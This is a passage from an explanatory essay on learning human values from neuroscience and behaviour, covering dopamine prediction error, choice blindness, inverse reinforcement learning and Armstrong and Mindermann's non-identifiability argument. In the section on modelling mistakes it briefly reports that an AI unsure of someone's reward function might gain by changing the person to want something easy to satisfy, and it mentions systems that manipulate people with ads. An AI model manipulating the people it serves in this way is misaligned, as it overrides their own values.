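# Learning human values from the neuroscience of motivation

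## The idea of learning values from the brain

Value learning is the attempt to build an AI system that learns what people value and acts on it, without anyone having to write the values in by hand. The two obvious kinds of evidence are what people choose and what they say. Both can mislead, because people regret purchases, keep habits they would like to drop, and give wrong accounts of their own reasons. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, have therefore proposed also using neuroscientists' models of how the brain works out what is rewarding, what is worth pursuing and what to do next. With these models, an AI might learn what a person values without relying only on what the person says and chooses.

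The proposal depends on a view about what values are. Turchin and Denkenberger (2019), in *Literature Review*, examined the theories of 22 authors in AI safety and found that most are close to either behaviourism or internalism. Behaviourists hold that values appear only in behaviour, such as choosing or approving. Internalists hold that values exist inside the brain, whether or not behaviour shows them. Anyone who wants to learn values from the brain is some kind of internalist, and can more easily than a behaviourist allow that a person's choices may not reflect her values.

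An AI that shops for a smoker must decide whether to buy cigarettes. She keeps buying them herself, which suggests that she values them, but she says she wants to stop and no longer enjoys smoking. Looking into her brain adds more candidates for what she values: the reward that nicotine delivers, the brain activity that tracks what she would pay for the next packet, the urge she feels when she sees a packet, the pleasure of smoking (now gone), the judgment she would reach by thinking through what smoking will do to her, her underlying inborn drives, and her idea of herself as someone who has quit. These may not agree, so someone has to specify which quantity in the brain counts as the value before the AI can use it to decide what to buy.

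### A short history

Luke Muehlhauser (2011) gave an early statement of the proposal in *A Crash Course in the Neuroscience of Human Motivation*, posted on the forum LessWrong. He surveyed the science and suggested that people who do not really know what they want might learn something from the algorithms that produce their wanting. His slightly older post, *The Neuroscience of Desire*, had already split the brain's reward system into liking, wanting and learning, and in 2012 he suggested that only one of the brain's several valuation systems should guide an AI. Others defined human values differently, according to Turchin and Denkenberger. Kaj Sotala identified values with concepts that people form from situations in which they were rewarded, while Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay started from emotional systems that all mammals share. At the end of 2024, in *My AGI safety research*, Steven Byrnes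 described reverse-engineering human social instincts as his main research project. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) published *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap that lists eight ways neuroscience might make AI safer. One is to infer the brain's loss and reward functions. (A loss function is the score that a learning system tries to make small.) They note that many of the ideas in the roadmap are "in embryonic form" and are found in white papers and blog posts.

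### Marr's three levels

The proposal concerns a particular way of describing the brain, usually expressed in terms from the vision scientist David Marr. Marr held that one can describe any information-processing system at three levels. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* summarizes his example of a cash register. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why, which for a cash register is the theory of addition, with rules such as that adding zero changes nothing. The algorithmic level covers which quantities the machine represents and the steps it uses to work with them. A cash register adds the least significant digits first and carries when the sum exceeds 9. The implementation level covers the physical parts, here wires and transistors.

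Now suppose that the till shows 2 when someone enters 7 plus 5, and 0 for 6 plus 4. An observer who sees only inputs and totals cannot say whether this is a broken adding machine or a sound machine with another job, that of giving the last digit of a sum. A map of the wires does not settle the question by itself. It would help to find that the machine works out a carry and then loses it on the way to the display, because a machine for last digits has no use for a carry. The smoker presents the same puzzle. Perhaps she values smoking and her brain is serving her well, or perhaps she values something else and the trouble lies in the steps between the value and the hand. The hope is that somewhere in her brain there is something like the lost carry. (The comparison flatters the brain a little. A till has a designer who can say what counts as a fault.)

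The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on levels of analysis, makes the same point about choice. Suppose someone reliably picks the option with the highest expected value, meaning its payoffs weighted by their probabilities. She may compute the expected values and compare them, pick whichever option pays best in the most likely case, or imagine a few possible outcomes and average them. These procedures give the same choice on easy problems, so her behaviour there doesn't show which one she uses. They lead to different errors on hard problems, and someone who knows her procedure can tell those errors from her preferences.

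The algorithmic level also helps explain the neural implementation below it. Recordings of where and when neurons fire can't be interpreted without a theory of what the firing represents. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) argue that an account of the algorithm identifies how a mechanism is organised, and that this adds to what the implementation level explains. In *Reinforcement learning with Marr*, Niv and Langdon (2016) report that many regard reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent learns to get more reward, as the "poster child" for Marr's scheme. This is because it has a goal (reward), algorithms that pursue the goal, and brain signals that closely resemble quantities in the algorithms. They add that questions remain open at every level.

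In practice the levels overlap. Mineault and colleagues put the brain's loss functions at the computational level because a loss function describes what the system is trying to achieve. But if some neurons carry a reward signal and others learn from it, reward is also part of the algorithm. Both classifications seem reasonable. Philosophers who favour mechanistic explanation would accept both, since they treat the levels as simplified descriptions of a single mechanism. For value learning, the important point is that the reward function is a claim about the inside of the agent, and two people who behave identically might have different reward functions.

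### Reward, value and prediction error

*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) uses the standard first example of learning from reward, Pavlov's dogs. The dogs were given a signal before food, and after a short while they salivated at the signal, before any food arrived. Reinforcement learning describes such cases with three quantities.

The reward function is the rule that says how good or bad each event is in itself, for the purpose of learning. The value function is the learned estimate of how much future reward to expect from a situation. The prediction error is the surprise: the reward just received, plus the reward newly expected, minus the reward previously expected. In symbols,

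$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $V(s)$ the value of the old situation and $V(s')$ the value of the new one. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less; *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* gives the full equations. After each step the learner nudges its old estimate in the direction of the error.

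Muehlhauser recounts an experiment by the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz that illustrates the quantities in two steps. A monkey hears a tone at irregular intervals, and after each tone a drop of water falls from a spout. We can assume that the water has a reward of 1 and the tone a reward of 0, that rewards are not discounted, and that the monkey corrects its estimates by half of each error.

At the start the monkey expects nothing. The tone produces no error and the water produces an error of +1, so the value of the tone rises to 0.5. On the next round the water produces an error of only +0.5, and the value of the tone rises to 0.75. After many rounds it is close to 1. The water now produces no error ($1 + 0 - 1 = 0$), but the tone produces an error of +1 ($0 + 1 - 0$) because nothing predicts it. If the tone sounds and no water follows, the error is −1.

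Schultz saw this pattern in single neurons that release dopamine. Early in training, they fired in a burst when the water came, but later they fired at the tone instead. They also fired in a burst when water came without a tone, and fell below their resting rate when the tone came without water. Peter Dayan and Read Montague recognised that temporal difference learning, a method from computer science, predicts this pattern.

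In this example, a researcher who took a burst of dopamine to mean "the monkey values this" would wrongly conclude that trained monkeys care about tones and are indifferent to water. The water's reward is 1 throughout, and the tone acquires value though it is not rewarding in itself, but the neurons' firing tracks neither reward nor value alone.

Models of addiction use the same arithmetic. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* models a person's decisions as a hierarchy, with whole plans at the top and detailed actions lower down. Each level has its own learned values, and the model traces addiction to a drug's effect on the dopamine circuit. In a model of this kind, a smoker can put a low value on smoking as a plan and a high value on reaching for the lighter, and both are values the smoker has really learned.

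As for where all this happens, Reeve and Lee (2012), in *Neuroscience and Human Motivation*, highlight 15 brain structures that matter for motivation. Proposals for value learning mostly need these:

- Dopamine neurons, in the midbrain, send out a signal that resembles prediction error.
- The striatum, deep under the cortex, receives much of that dopamine and helps to learn which actions and cues pay off.
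- The orbitofrontal cortex, above the eye sockets, helps to represent particular outcomes and how good they are at the moment.
- The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the midline behind the forehead, shows activity that rises and falls with how much a person would give for an option.
- The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, monitors bodily needs such as food and water and helps to set off the behaviour that meets them.

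### What the 2011 survey claimed

Muehlhauser argued that values had become measurable. Economists since Milton Friedman had claimed only that people behave *as if* they maximised expected utility (how much one wants each outcome, weighted by its probability), without claiming anything about what happens in the brain. Muehlhauser replied that neuroscientists had found neurons whose firing rates encode expected utility.

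Some of Muehlhauser's evidence concerns probability. Tanji and Evarts (1976) trained monkeys to expect water for either pushing or pulling. When a "ready" light came on without indicating which movement would be required, the neurons for both movements became weakly active. When a second cue indicated the movement, activity in its neurons doubled, and the neurons for the other movement returned to their resting rate. Muehlhauser finds it tempting to explain this as the monkeys going from fifty-fifty to certainty, but he doesn't claim that the explanation is correct. Basso and Wurtz (1997) later varied the number of possible targets for an eye movement from one to eight, and found that preparatory activity for each target decreased as the number of targets increased.

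Louie and Glimcher (2010) came closer to measuring value. They let two monkeys choose between 0.13 millilitres of juice at once and 0.2 millilitres after a delay of 2, 4, 8 or 12 seconds. They used many of these choices to work out how steeply each monkey discounted delayed rewards, and found that one was more impatient than the other. Neurons in a brain area involved in the choice fired less as the delay grew, following the same curve as the monkey's discounting.

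Muehlhauser says that much of the piece paraphrases a single book, Paul Glimcher's *Foundations of Neuroeconomic Analysis*, and that his purpose is to summarise, not to argue. Readers pointed out problems with his description of human utilities as numbers from 0 to 1,000 in units of nerve impulses per second. One objected that the brain often encodes quantities across groups of neurons, and another that things people regard as bad could come out strongly positive on such a scale. The survey covers in detail how the brain compares options once they have values, but it leaves out how the brain generates and stores those values, which is where a value learner would want the most detail. Muehlhauser omits the theories about this because he considers them far more speculative.

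Another difficulty is that Louie and Glimcher could tell that the neurons tracked value because the firing matched the choices. If a brain signal must match choices to count as a measure of value, it is not obvious how it could ever correct a choice. The best reply is that researchers can calibrate the signal where choices are trustworthy, as when a thirsty monkey chooses juice, and then apply it where they are not. That may work, but it assumes that the signal means the same thing for cigarettes as it does for juice.

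### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the case for learning values from the brain runs as follows.

1. *Openness*: what people do and say leaves open what they value.
2. *Computation*: the brain arrives at valuations by definite algorithms.
3. *Recovery*: researchers can recover those algorithms, and the quantities in them, from data.
4. *Authority*: what they recover is what an AI should serve.

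Someone might reject Openness on the grounds that choices and words are enough, given sensible assumptions about how people err. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour, is the best-known attempt at this. If it works on people, brain data become an unnecessary expense. Luke Muehlhauser gives an example on the other side. He swaps the L and P keys on his computer to prank a friend, and then, knowing he has done so, tries to type his name and types "Puke". He typed it intentionally, but it would be a mistake to infer that he wanted it. Nobody needs a brain scan to see that, so the example supports Openness about behaviour alone better than it supports scanning.

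Computation is broadly well supported. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on reinforcement learning describes a well-defined network of brain regions that approximates such an algorithm. Objections concern how widely this account applies. Dopamine neurons do not all behave alike, and *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* notes a continuing debate over how completely the match with prediction error generalises. Byrnes, who builds on this science, warns in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety* that "there is never a neuroscience consensus". It would be more damaging to find that the brain runs several valuation algorithms with conflicting results. Computation would then still be true, but a cigarette would have no single value.

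Even if the algorithms are in the brain, Recovery is open to doubt because different algorithms can fit the same data. Mineault and colleagues report that networks trained to predict the next word and networks trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting brain activity in people listening to podcasts. The listeners spoke only English, so they were presumably not translating from German, but the fit alone could not rule that out. Mineault and colleagues still think it may be possible to infer the reward function from dopamine signals, with complications.

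A more modest version of the proposal needs less from Recovery. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, Sarma and Hay observe that a system that learns values from behaviour must start with rough assumptions about what it is looking for. Neuroscience could supply those assumptions, and the system could learn the rest by observing behaviour. Even a partial recovery would then be useful.

The premise of authority differs from the others because no experiment could establish it on its own. Even if researchers had recovered everything, and some signal in the smoker's brain unmistakably favoured the cigarette, we could still ask whether the AI ought to buy her one. Mineault and colleagues partly concede this when they propose to screen human reward functions, implement the relevant ones and discard what is undesirable, such as aggression and power-seeking. But whoever screens a reward function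 needs a standard other than that function. A defender can say that the standard is in the brain too, perhaps in the smoker's capacity to think through the consequences and judge them. That may well be right, but then one brain process overrules another, and the defender needs a reason for ranking it higher other than that it is in the brain.

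## Why choices and self-report leave values open

The smoker would pose no puzzle if she could tell an AI what she values, or if the AI could work it out by watching her. Under the premise of Openness, neither is possible. Psychologists have tested for decades what people know about their own minds, often by asking them to explain choices whose causes the experimenters had arranged.

### What people say about their choices

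Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed such experiments and added their own. Posing as market researchers, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The four pairs were identical. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that position had mattered when the interviewer raised it. Position also influenced 378 people who judged four different nightgowns. (Nisbett and Wilson had set out to manipulate the smell of the garments, without success, and found the position effect by accident.)

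In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later did a word association task in which they named things such as a detergent. Learning a relevant pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, such as "Tide" for the detergent, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all of them could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said, for example, that their mothers used Tide or that they liked the box.

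Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own responses by reporting whatever cause seems plausible, based on a theory about what usually causes such responses, rather than by observing the actual cause. In one experiment that supports this, people read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. The experimenters removed a description of the baby's messy crib from some copies, which made no measurable difference to the passage's emotional impact. Yet 86% of those who had read the description thought it had increased the impact, and people who had not read it predicted much the same. If people with and without an experience give the same account of its effects, the account probably doesn't come from the experience.

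Nisbett and Wilson's theory also implies that people's reports will be accurate when the real influence is easy to notice and is a plausible cause, as when someone takes an umbrella because it is raining. They admit that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. So the experiments show that people can be confidently wrong about their reasons, but not how often they are wrong in ordinary life.

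Most of these reports concern causes, whereas the smoker who says she wants to stop is reporting a want. She could be right about it without knowing where it came from. But Nisbett and Wilson also describe cases in which people's reports of their feelings and motives don't match their behaviour. Valins and Ray (1967) showed pictures of snakes to people who feared them, and played sounds that the participants took for their own heartbeats. The beat sped up at a slide that announced an electric shock, but stayed steady for the snakes. The participants then went closer to a live boa constrictor than a comparison group did, yet reported no less fear. Perhaps their fear had fallen without their noticing, or perhaps they were just as frightened but more willing to approach. An AI that had both their reports and their behaviour would still have to decide which to rely on.

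*Choice blindness* experiments test whether people notice when they get something they didn't choose. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants caught 46 of 354 swaps (13%) on the spot, and no more than 26% when the researchers also counted what they said afterwards. Independent raters found the explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional after a swap as after a real choice. About 13% of the explanations after a swap mentioned something that only the rejected face had, while about 11% could only have been about the original choice, as when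 someone praised the smile of a woman who wasn't smiling.

Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, report that other researchers have replicated choice blindness in a variety of domains. The size of the effect varies a good deal. Participants in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* detected 107 of 264 manipulations (40.5%). In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents detected about 10% of manipulations at the time but more than half in retrospect, which suggests that some people notice a manipulation and don't mention it.

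*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this by measuring pupils, which widen with surprise. The researchers showed 41 people 30 pairs of colour photographs and swapped the chosen photograph eight times. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers explained the trick and asked which pictures had been wrong, participants identified most of the rest, bringing the total to 92%. Ten people never objected, yet they later identified an average of 6.7 of the eight swaps. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Pupils also widened at swaps that participants had not objected to. In a second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white faces, participants never reported about a quarter of the swaps, at the time or later. Grassi and colleagues also gave people five seconds to look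 at each picture and used no sleight of hand, so many participants in the 2005 study may really have been fooled.

This is only partly reassuring for a value learner. Eight of the ten people who never objected said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they hadn't chosen. They knew what they preferred but told the experimenter something else, so an AI that relied on their words would have learned the wrong preference.

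Some researchers have tried to measure how accurate self-reports are. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which people chose between options that differed in several respects, as rental homes do, and then said how they had decided. The researchers fitted a computational model to the choices and compared it with people's reports. *Self-Interpretability* (2025), a paper on whether language models can describe their own decision processes, cites Morris's work as evidence that humans sometimes can. *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* (2023) compared 2,191 people's reports of how much they wanted various outcomes with the preferences that their choices revealed.

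Both studies grade self-reports against choices, which is a sensible way to find out whether people know how they choose. But a smoker who says she wants to stop and keeps buying cigarettes gets a low score for self-knowledge, even if she is right about what she values and wrong to buy them. The test is useful for learning values only if choices are a good guide to them.

### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

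Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. An AI that knew a person's reward function could pursue her goals better than she does and help her in situations she has never faced, which it could not do by merely copying her.

The first methods, by Ng and Russell in 2000 and Abbeel and Ng in 2004, looked for a reward function that made the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by as much as possible. Most later ones assume "noisy rationality", meaning that people choose partly at random but favour better options. The probability of choosing an option $a$ depends on its value $V(a)$:

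$$P(a) \propto e^{V(a)}.$$

Suppose the smoker passes a kiosk a hundred times and buys cigarettes ninety times. The odds are 9 to 1, so an AI that assumes noisy rationality concludes that buying is worth $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ more to her than walking past. It would reach the same conclusion if she regretted all ninety purchases. Random mistakes cancel out over time, but a mistake that someone makes consistently looks like a strong preference. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that people make many of their mistakes consistently.

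Researchers already knew that even a perfectly rational agent's behaviour doesn't determine a unique reward function. Adding a constant to every reward, or doubling them all, leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but this is harmless because the ranking of outcomes also stays the same. Some subtler changes to the reward also leave the best behaviour unchanged, though observing a rational agent in enough different environments can remove much of this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an ambiguity that comes from irrationality, which further observation may not remove.

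### Why every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward function $R$ assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The planner $p$ takes a reward function and turns it into a policy $\pi$, a complete list of what the person does in every situation. All her biases and limitations belong to the planner. So

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

They generously assume that the AI knows $\pi$ perfectly and so can predict everything the person will do. It then has to find $p$ and $R$, which is a little like finding two numbers from their product.

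Take a single situation, the smoker at the kiosk, with two possible actions. She buys. At least three pairs of planner and reward function predict this:

| Pair | Reward for buying | Reward for leaving | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the action with the higher reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Buys, whatever the rewards are |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the action with the lower reward |

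An AI that accepted the rational pair would keep her supplied with cigarettes. If it accepted the anti-rational pair, it would keep them away from her, and if it accepted the indifferent pair, it would have no reason to do either. More observations don't show which pair is correct. Suppose she leaves whenever no packets are on display. The rational pair then gives leaving a reward of 1 in that situation, the anti-rational pair gives it −1, and the indifferent planner adds "leave" to its list. Most people would say that she would rather not smoke and that the sight of a packet overpowers her, but that explanation fits her behavior no better than the other three.

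Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that maps the reward function to the policy, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever reward function it is given.

An AI might instead try to limit its regret, the difference between the best result it could have achieved and the result it did achieve. With rewards between −1 and 1, the greatest possible regret at the kiosk is 2, when the AI brings about an action worth −1 but could have brought about one worth 1. If the AI can't rule out any reward function, its best option is to toss a coin, which still leaves an expected regret of 1 in the worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show more generally that, whatever the AI does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the greatest possible.

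Scientists face the same problem when they fit a curve to data, because infinitely many curves pass through any set of points. They deal with it by preferring simple curves. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an AI can't solve its version of the problem by preferring the simplest pair of planner and reward function. In the argument that follows, they measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing.

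1. Every pair that fits already contains the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. A short program can construct each of the three pairs in the table from the policy. To get the rational pair, for example, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. These pairs are therefore about as simple as a pair can be.
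3. Given any pair, one can reverse every reward and also reverse the planner, so that it pursues the opposite of the reward it receives. The behaviour is the same, and the program is longer by only a couple of minus signs. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.
4. The pair that people would consider sensible is probably more complicated than the three in the table, because it contains information about the size of each bias.

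They illustrate the last step with the anchoring bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A sensible account of their preferences would have to include how much of each price was due to the bias, and why the bias seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what is rational also differ between cultures, between people in the same culture, and even within one person over time. Whoever writes down a "sensible" pair therefore has to make choices that the policy doesn't determine.

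The first three steps hold for any reasonable programming language, though not for one designed to give the sensible pair a one-character name. The fourth is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann say. But the third is a problem on its own, since an AI that can't tell a person's values from their opposite has learned very little. There is also no obvious way to fix the measure of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three pairs in the table but should still allow mixtures of them.

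Armstrong gave an informal version of the argument in a forum post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. A commenter suggested assuming that people learn from experience. Suppose a toddler repeatedly chooses between a cupcake and a cricket. The first time, she eats the cricket and cries, but by the fiftieth time she reliably eats the cupcake and smiles. The change suggests that she prefers cupcakes, and her crying and smiling then become useful evidence too. This method seems reasonable for toddlers, but it needs a further assumption to distinguish learning what is good from becoming addicted. Smokers also buy more cigarettes as they gain experience, so the method would treat their addiction as the gradual discovery of something good.

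### Modelling mistakes

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, makes a related argument without a theorem. In his "easy goal inference problem", an AI has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. The problem is easy only in that the AI has complete data on the person's behavior, and Christiano thinks it remains wide open.

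According to Christiano, an AI that only has to drive as well as a good driver can imitate one, but an AI that has to make better decisions than any available expert needs to know which parts of human behaviour to keep and which to discard. Ordinary machine learning can't provide this, because it selects models for predictive accuracy, and an AI that followed a perfectly accurate model of the smoker would buy exactly as many cigarettes as she does. Any improvement over imitation has to come from a model of her mistakes, which is why he calls this error model "the main affair".

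In narrow domains a crude error model may be good enough. Christiano's example is driving from one place to another, where people behave fairly rationally and one can treat the rest as noise. He doubts that this would work for designing a city or running a company. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have developed models of more specific errors. Evans and colleagues (2015) inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues) models people as planners who search for a while, act, and then plan again, which lets an AI infer a goal from a failed attempt to reach it. Another method, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try, starts by assuming noisy rationality and then adjusts its model of how people plan to fit their behaviour.

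These methods don't contradict the theorem, because each assumes something about what mistakes look like. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because they concern what counts as rational and which rewards are likely, and observation alone can't establish them. In practice the assumptions may be good. A shopper who walks to a café, finds it closed and walks to another probably wanted coffee, and it would be unreasonable to infer that she wanted to see a closed door. The smoker's behaviour is harder to interpret because people disagree about which part of it is the mistake.

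Another problem arises if the AI can influence the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the sales that people love the product. They also show that an AI that is slightly unsure of someone's reward function may expect to do better by changing her so that she pursues something easy to satisfy. To rule this out, we have to establish that her new behaviour doesn't express her real reward function, and we can't do that from her behaviour alone.

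### Looking inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest one possible solution in an appendix, using an example in which Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. She has to call or fold. If she wants money, she should call when she thinks she will probably win, but if she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win big, she should call when she thinks she will probably lose.

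Suppose Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She might want the money and have estimated from her cards that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that she probably will. She makes the same choice in both cases, although her goals in this hand are opposite. But the algorithms behind the choice are different, so anyone who could read them could tell which goal she had. This is the best argument for using neuroscience in value learning.

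Two qualifications apply. If Alice were human, one could probably find out by watching her play other hands, particularly if she knew Bob's cards in some of them, though Armstrong and Mindermann reply that such inferences already rely on many normative assumptions. Also, the algorithms are easy to read because their variables have names such as "probability of winning". Neurons have no such labels, so a researcher would have to find out what their activity represents, which Armstrong and Mindermann identify as the old problem of how symbols get their meaning.

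Suppose researchers solve that problem and find a quantity in the smoker's brain that is higher for buying than for leaving, and when they lower it, she buys less. This is evidence against the indifferent pair, under which changing the rewards would not change what she does. But it does not rule out the anti-rational pair, because we can still describe the same neurons as encoding the negative of her reward, and the rest of her brain as trying to get as little reward as possible. Hardly anyone would believe this description, and rightly so, but we reject it because we assume that people generally pursue what they value, and that assumption does not come from the brain scan.

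That assumption is easy to accept, but others are more controversial. Two processes might contribute to the smoker's decision. When she thinks about the consequences, she values buying at −1 compared with leaving, but the sight of the packet adds a craving worth +2. Her brain adds the two numbers, and she buys because the total is +1. A researcher who knew this would know everything relevant about how she decides. He could say that her value is −1 and that the craving is a bias. Or he could say that the craving is one of her values too, in which case buying is worth +1 to her and she has made no mistake. Both descriptions fit every measurement he could make.

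In his forum post, Armstrong makes the same point with a simple agent. The agent presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then it presses a different button. The switch might force the agent to act against its preferences, free it from a constraint, or change what it enjoys. We know the agent's whole algorithm, but nothing in it favours one of these interpretations over the others.

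A commenter objected that an agent this simple has no more preferences than a retractable pen. Armstrong answered that many unexamined human values also change with random influences whose relevance is unclear. Another commenter proposed that an agent has a reward function if it works by predicting the consequences of its actions and choosing those that score highest. A chess program does this, and the smoker sometimes does too. This criterion is attractive because it refers to how the agent works, so neuroscience could help apply it. But it doesn't settle every case. Armstrong had asked whether a chess program that protects its bishops wants to keep them, or wants to win and has a badly programmed estimate of their worth. A programmer who read the code would find a high number for bishops, but would still need to know whether it represented a goal or an estimate of how much bishops help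 the program win.

Defenders of the neuroscientific approach can accept this and reply that everyone who interprets other people relies on normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. An AI could use these assumptions too. Knowledge of the brain's algorithm would then make the problem smaller, because the AI would no longer have to choose between all possible reward functions. People would instead have to decide what to make of a few real quantities, such as a craving and a considered judgment. This seems right, and it makes the brain data worth having (though some economists deny that neural data have any bearing on preferences), but people still have to make that decision themselves.

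Armstrong later tried to supply it. He starts from what he calls basic or partial preferences, which are judgments people make within their own mental models, such as that one outcome is better than another, that an action was a mistake, or that some behaviour is foolish. He also counts judgments a person would have made in other reasonable situations, such as wanting sushi if she had walked past a sushi restaurant, but not judgments she would make only after brain surgery. Since these preferences conflict, the AI weights them by strength and combines them, taking into account her preferences about her own preferences.

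The smoker's thought "that was stupid" counts as a preference, and so does her wish that she didn't want cigarettes. But so does her thought that a cigarette would be nice right now, so the result depends on how these preferences are weighted. Armstrong admits that some of the choices in his procedure are somewhat arbitrary, and he aims for an adequate result rather than the best one. One reader worried that many people have terrible views about which of their preferences should prevail. Armstrong replied that in such cases he would give more weight to the preferences themselves, which is again a normative choice. His procedure also requires access to people's mental models. If the AI has to ask people about their models, the errors that Nisbett and Wilson documented will affect the answers. For the AI to read the models from the brain instead, researchers must first learn to recognise a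 judgment there and measure its strength.

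## Reward and whether it can be read from dopamine

Reward has a precise definition and a well-studied signal in the brain, so it is an obvious place to look for what a person values. The philosopher Patrick Butlin has considered whether an AI should aim to promote people's reward functions. An AI with that aim would first have to find out what those functions are, and the most promising evidence comes from dopamine.

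Neuroscientists once thought dopamine measured reward, and that animals acted to get as much of it as they could. Caplin and Dean recount in *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics* how recordings like Schultz's disproved this, because a reward the monkey fully expected produced no burst. Schultz, Dayan and Montague published the prediction-error explanation in 1997, and *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* lists more than 20 monkey studies that support it.

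A prediction error depends partly on reward, so researchers might be able to infer reward from dopamine. This requires that dopamine signals prediction errors and that those errors contain enough information to recover the reward.

### Testing every prediction-error model at once

In most human studies, researchers assume that reward is proportional to something like money, choose a learning rule that supplies the expectations, calculate the prediction errors, and look for brain activity that correlates with them. Caplin and Dean think such correlations prove little. When they simulated one published experiment, the rewards and the errors from two different learning rules changed in almost the same way from trial to trial, so activity that correlated with any one of them would have correlated with all three.

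They therefore ask whether there is *any* way of assigning rewards and expectations that would turn the measured activity into a prediction error. In their set-up a person holds a lottery with known odds and then learns which prize she has won. With only two prizes, say winning \$5 and losing \$5, a suitable assignment exists if and only if the activity obeys three rules:

- *Coherent prize dominance*: if winning produces more activity than losing under one lottery, it does so under every lottery in which both can happen.
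- *Coherent lottery dominance*: if winning produces more activity when the odds of winning were poor than when they were good, then so does losing.
- *No surprise equivalence*: a prize that the person was certain to get always produces the same activity, whether it is good or bad.

These rules exclude some rival theories. If dopamine signalled how surprising an event is, a win would produce more activity than a loss when the chance of winning was 1%, and less when it was 99%. This would break the rule about prizes. If dopamine signalled reward itself, a certain win would produce more activity than a certain loss, which would break the rule about certainty.

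*Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error* (Caplin, 2010) describes a test with 14 people, two of whom the team excluded because they moved too much. Participants started with \$100 and won or lost \$5 on each trial, with a probability of winning of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A brain scanner recorded activity in the nucleus accumbens, a dopamine-rich part of the striatum. When the researchers pooled the data as if they came from one person, all three rules held. *Testing the Reward Prediction Error Hypothesis with an Axiomatic Model* (Rutledge, Dean and colleagues, 2010) reports that activity in the striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex also satisfied the rules. Activity in the anterior insula did not, so no prediction-error model can describe it.

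But scanners measure blood oxygen, not dopamine. Caplin also warns that the signal in the nucleus accumbens may combine two signals with different timing. Stenner, Rutledge and colleagues found no single error signal when they recorded electrical activity from the same area in people with epilepsy (*No unified reward prediction error in local field potentials*, 2015).

Even a perfect result would tell a value learner only the order of the rewards, because the rules allow any change to the numbers that preserves that order. With two prizes, the experiment shows only that people find winning \$5 more rewarding than losing it. Caplin also asks whether these "rewards" are rewards in the ordinary sense of the word. He and Dean note that dopamine is supposed to respond to unexpected changes in *lifetime* reward, which includes news about the future. Money, for example, is rewarding mostly because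 of what it will buy. In the notation of prediction errors, what Caplin and Dean call the reward of a prize is $r + \gamma V(s')$, so it doesn't separate what is good in itself from what is good only because it predicts something else good.

### Many neurons, many expectations

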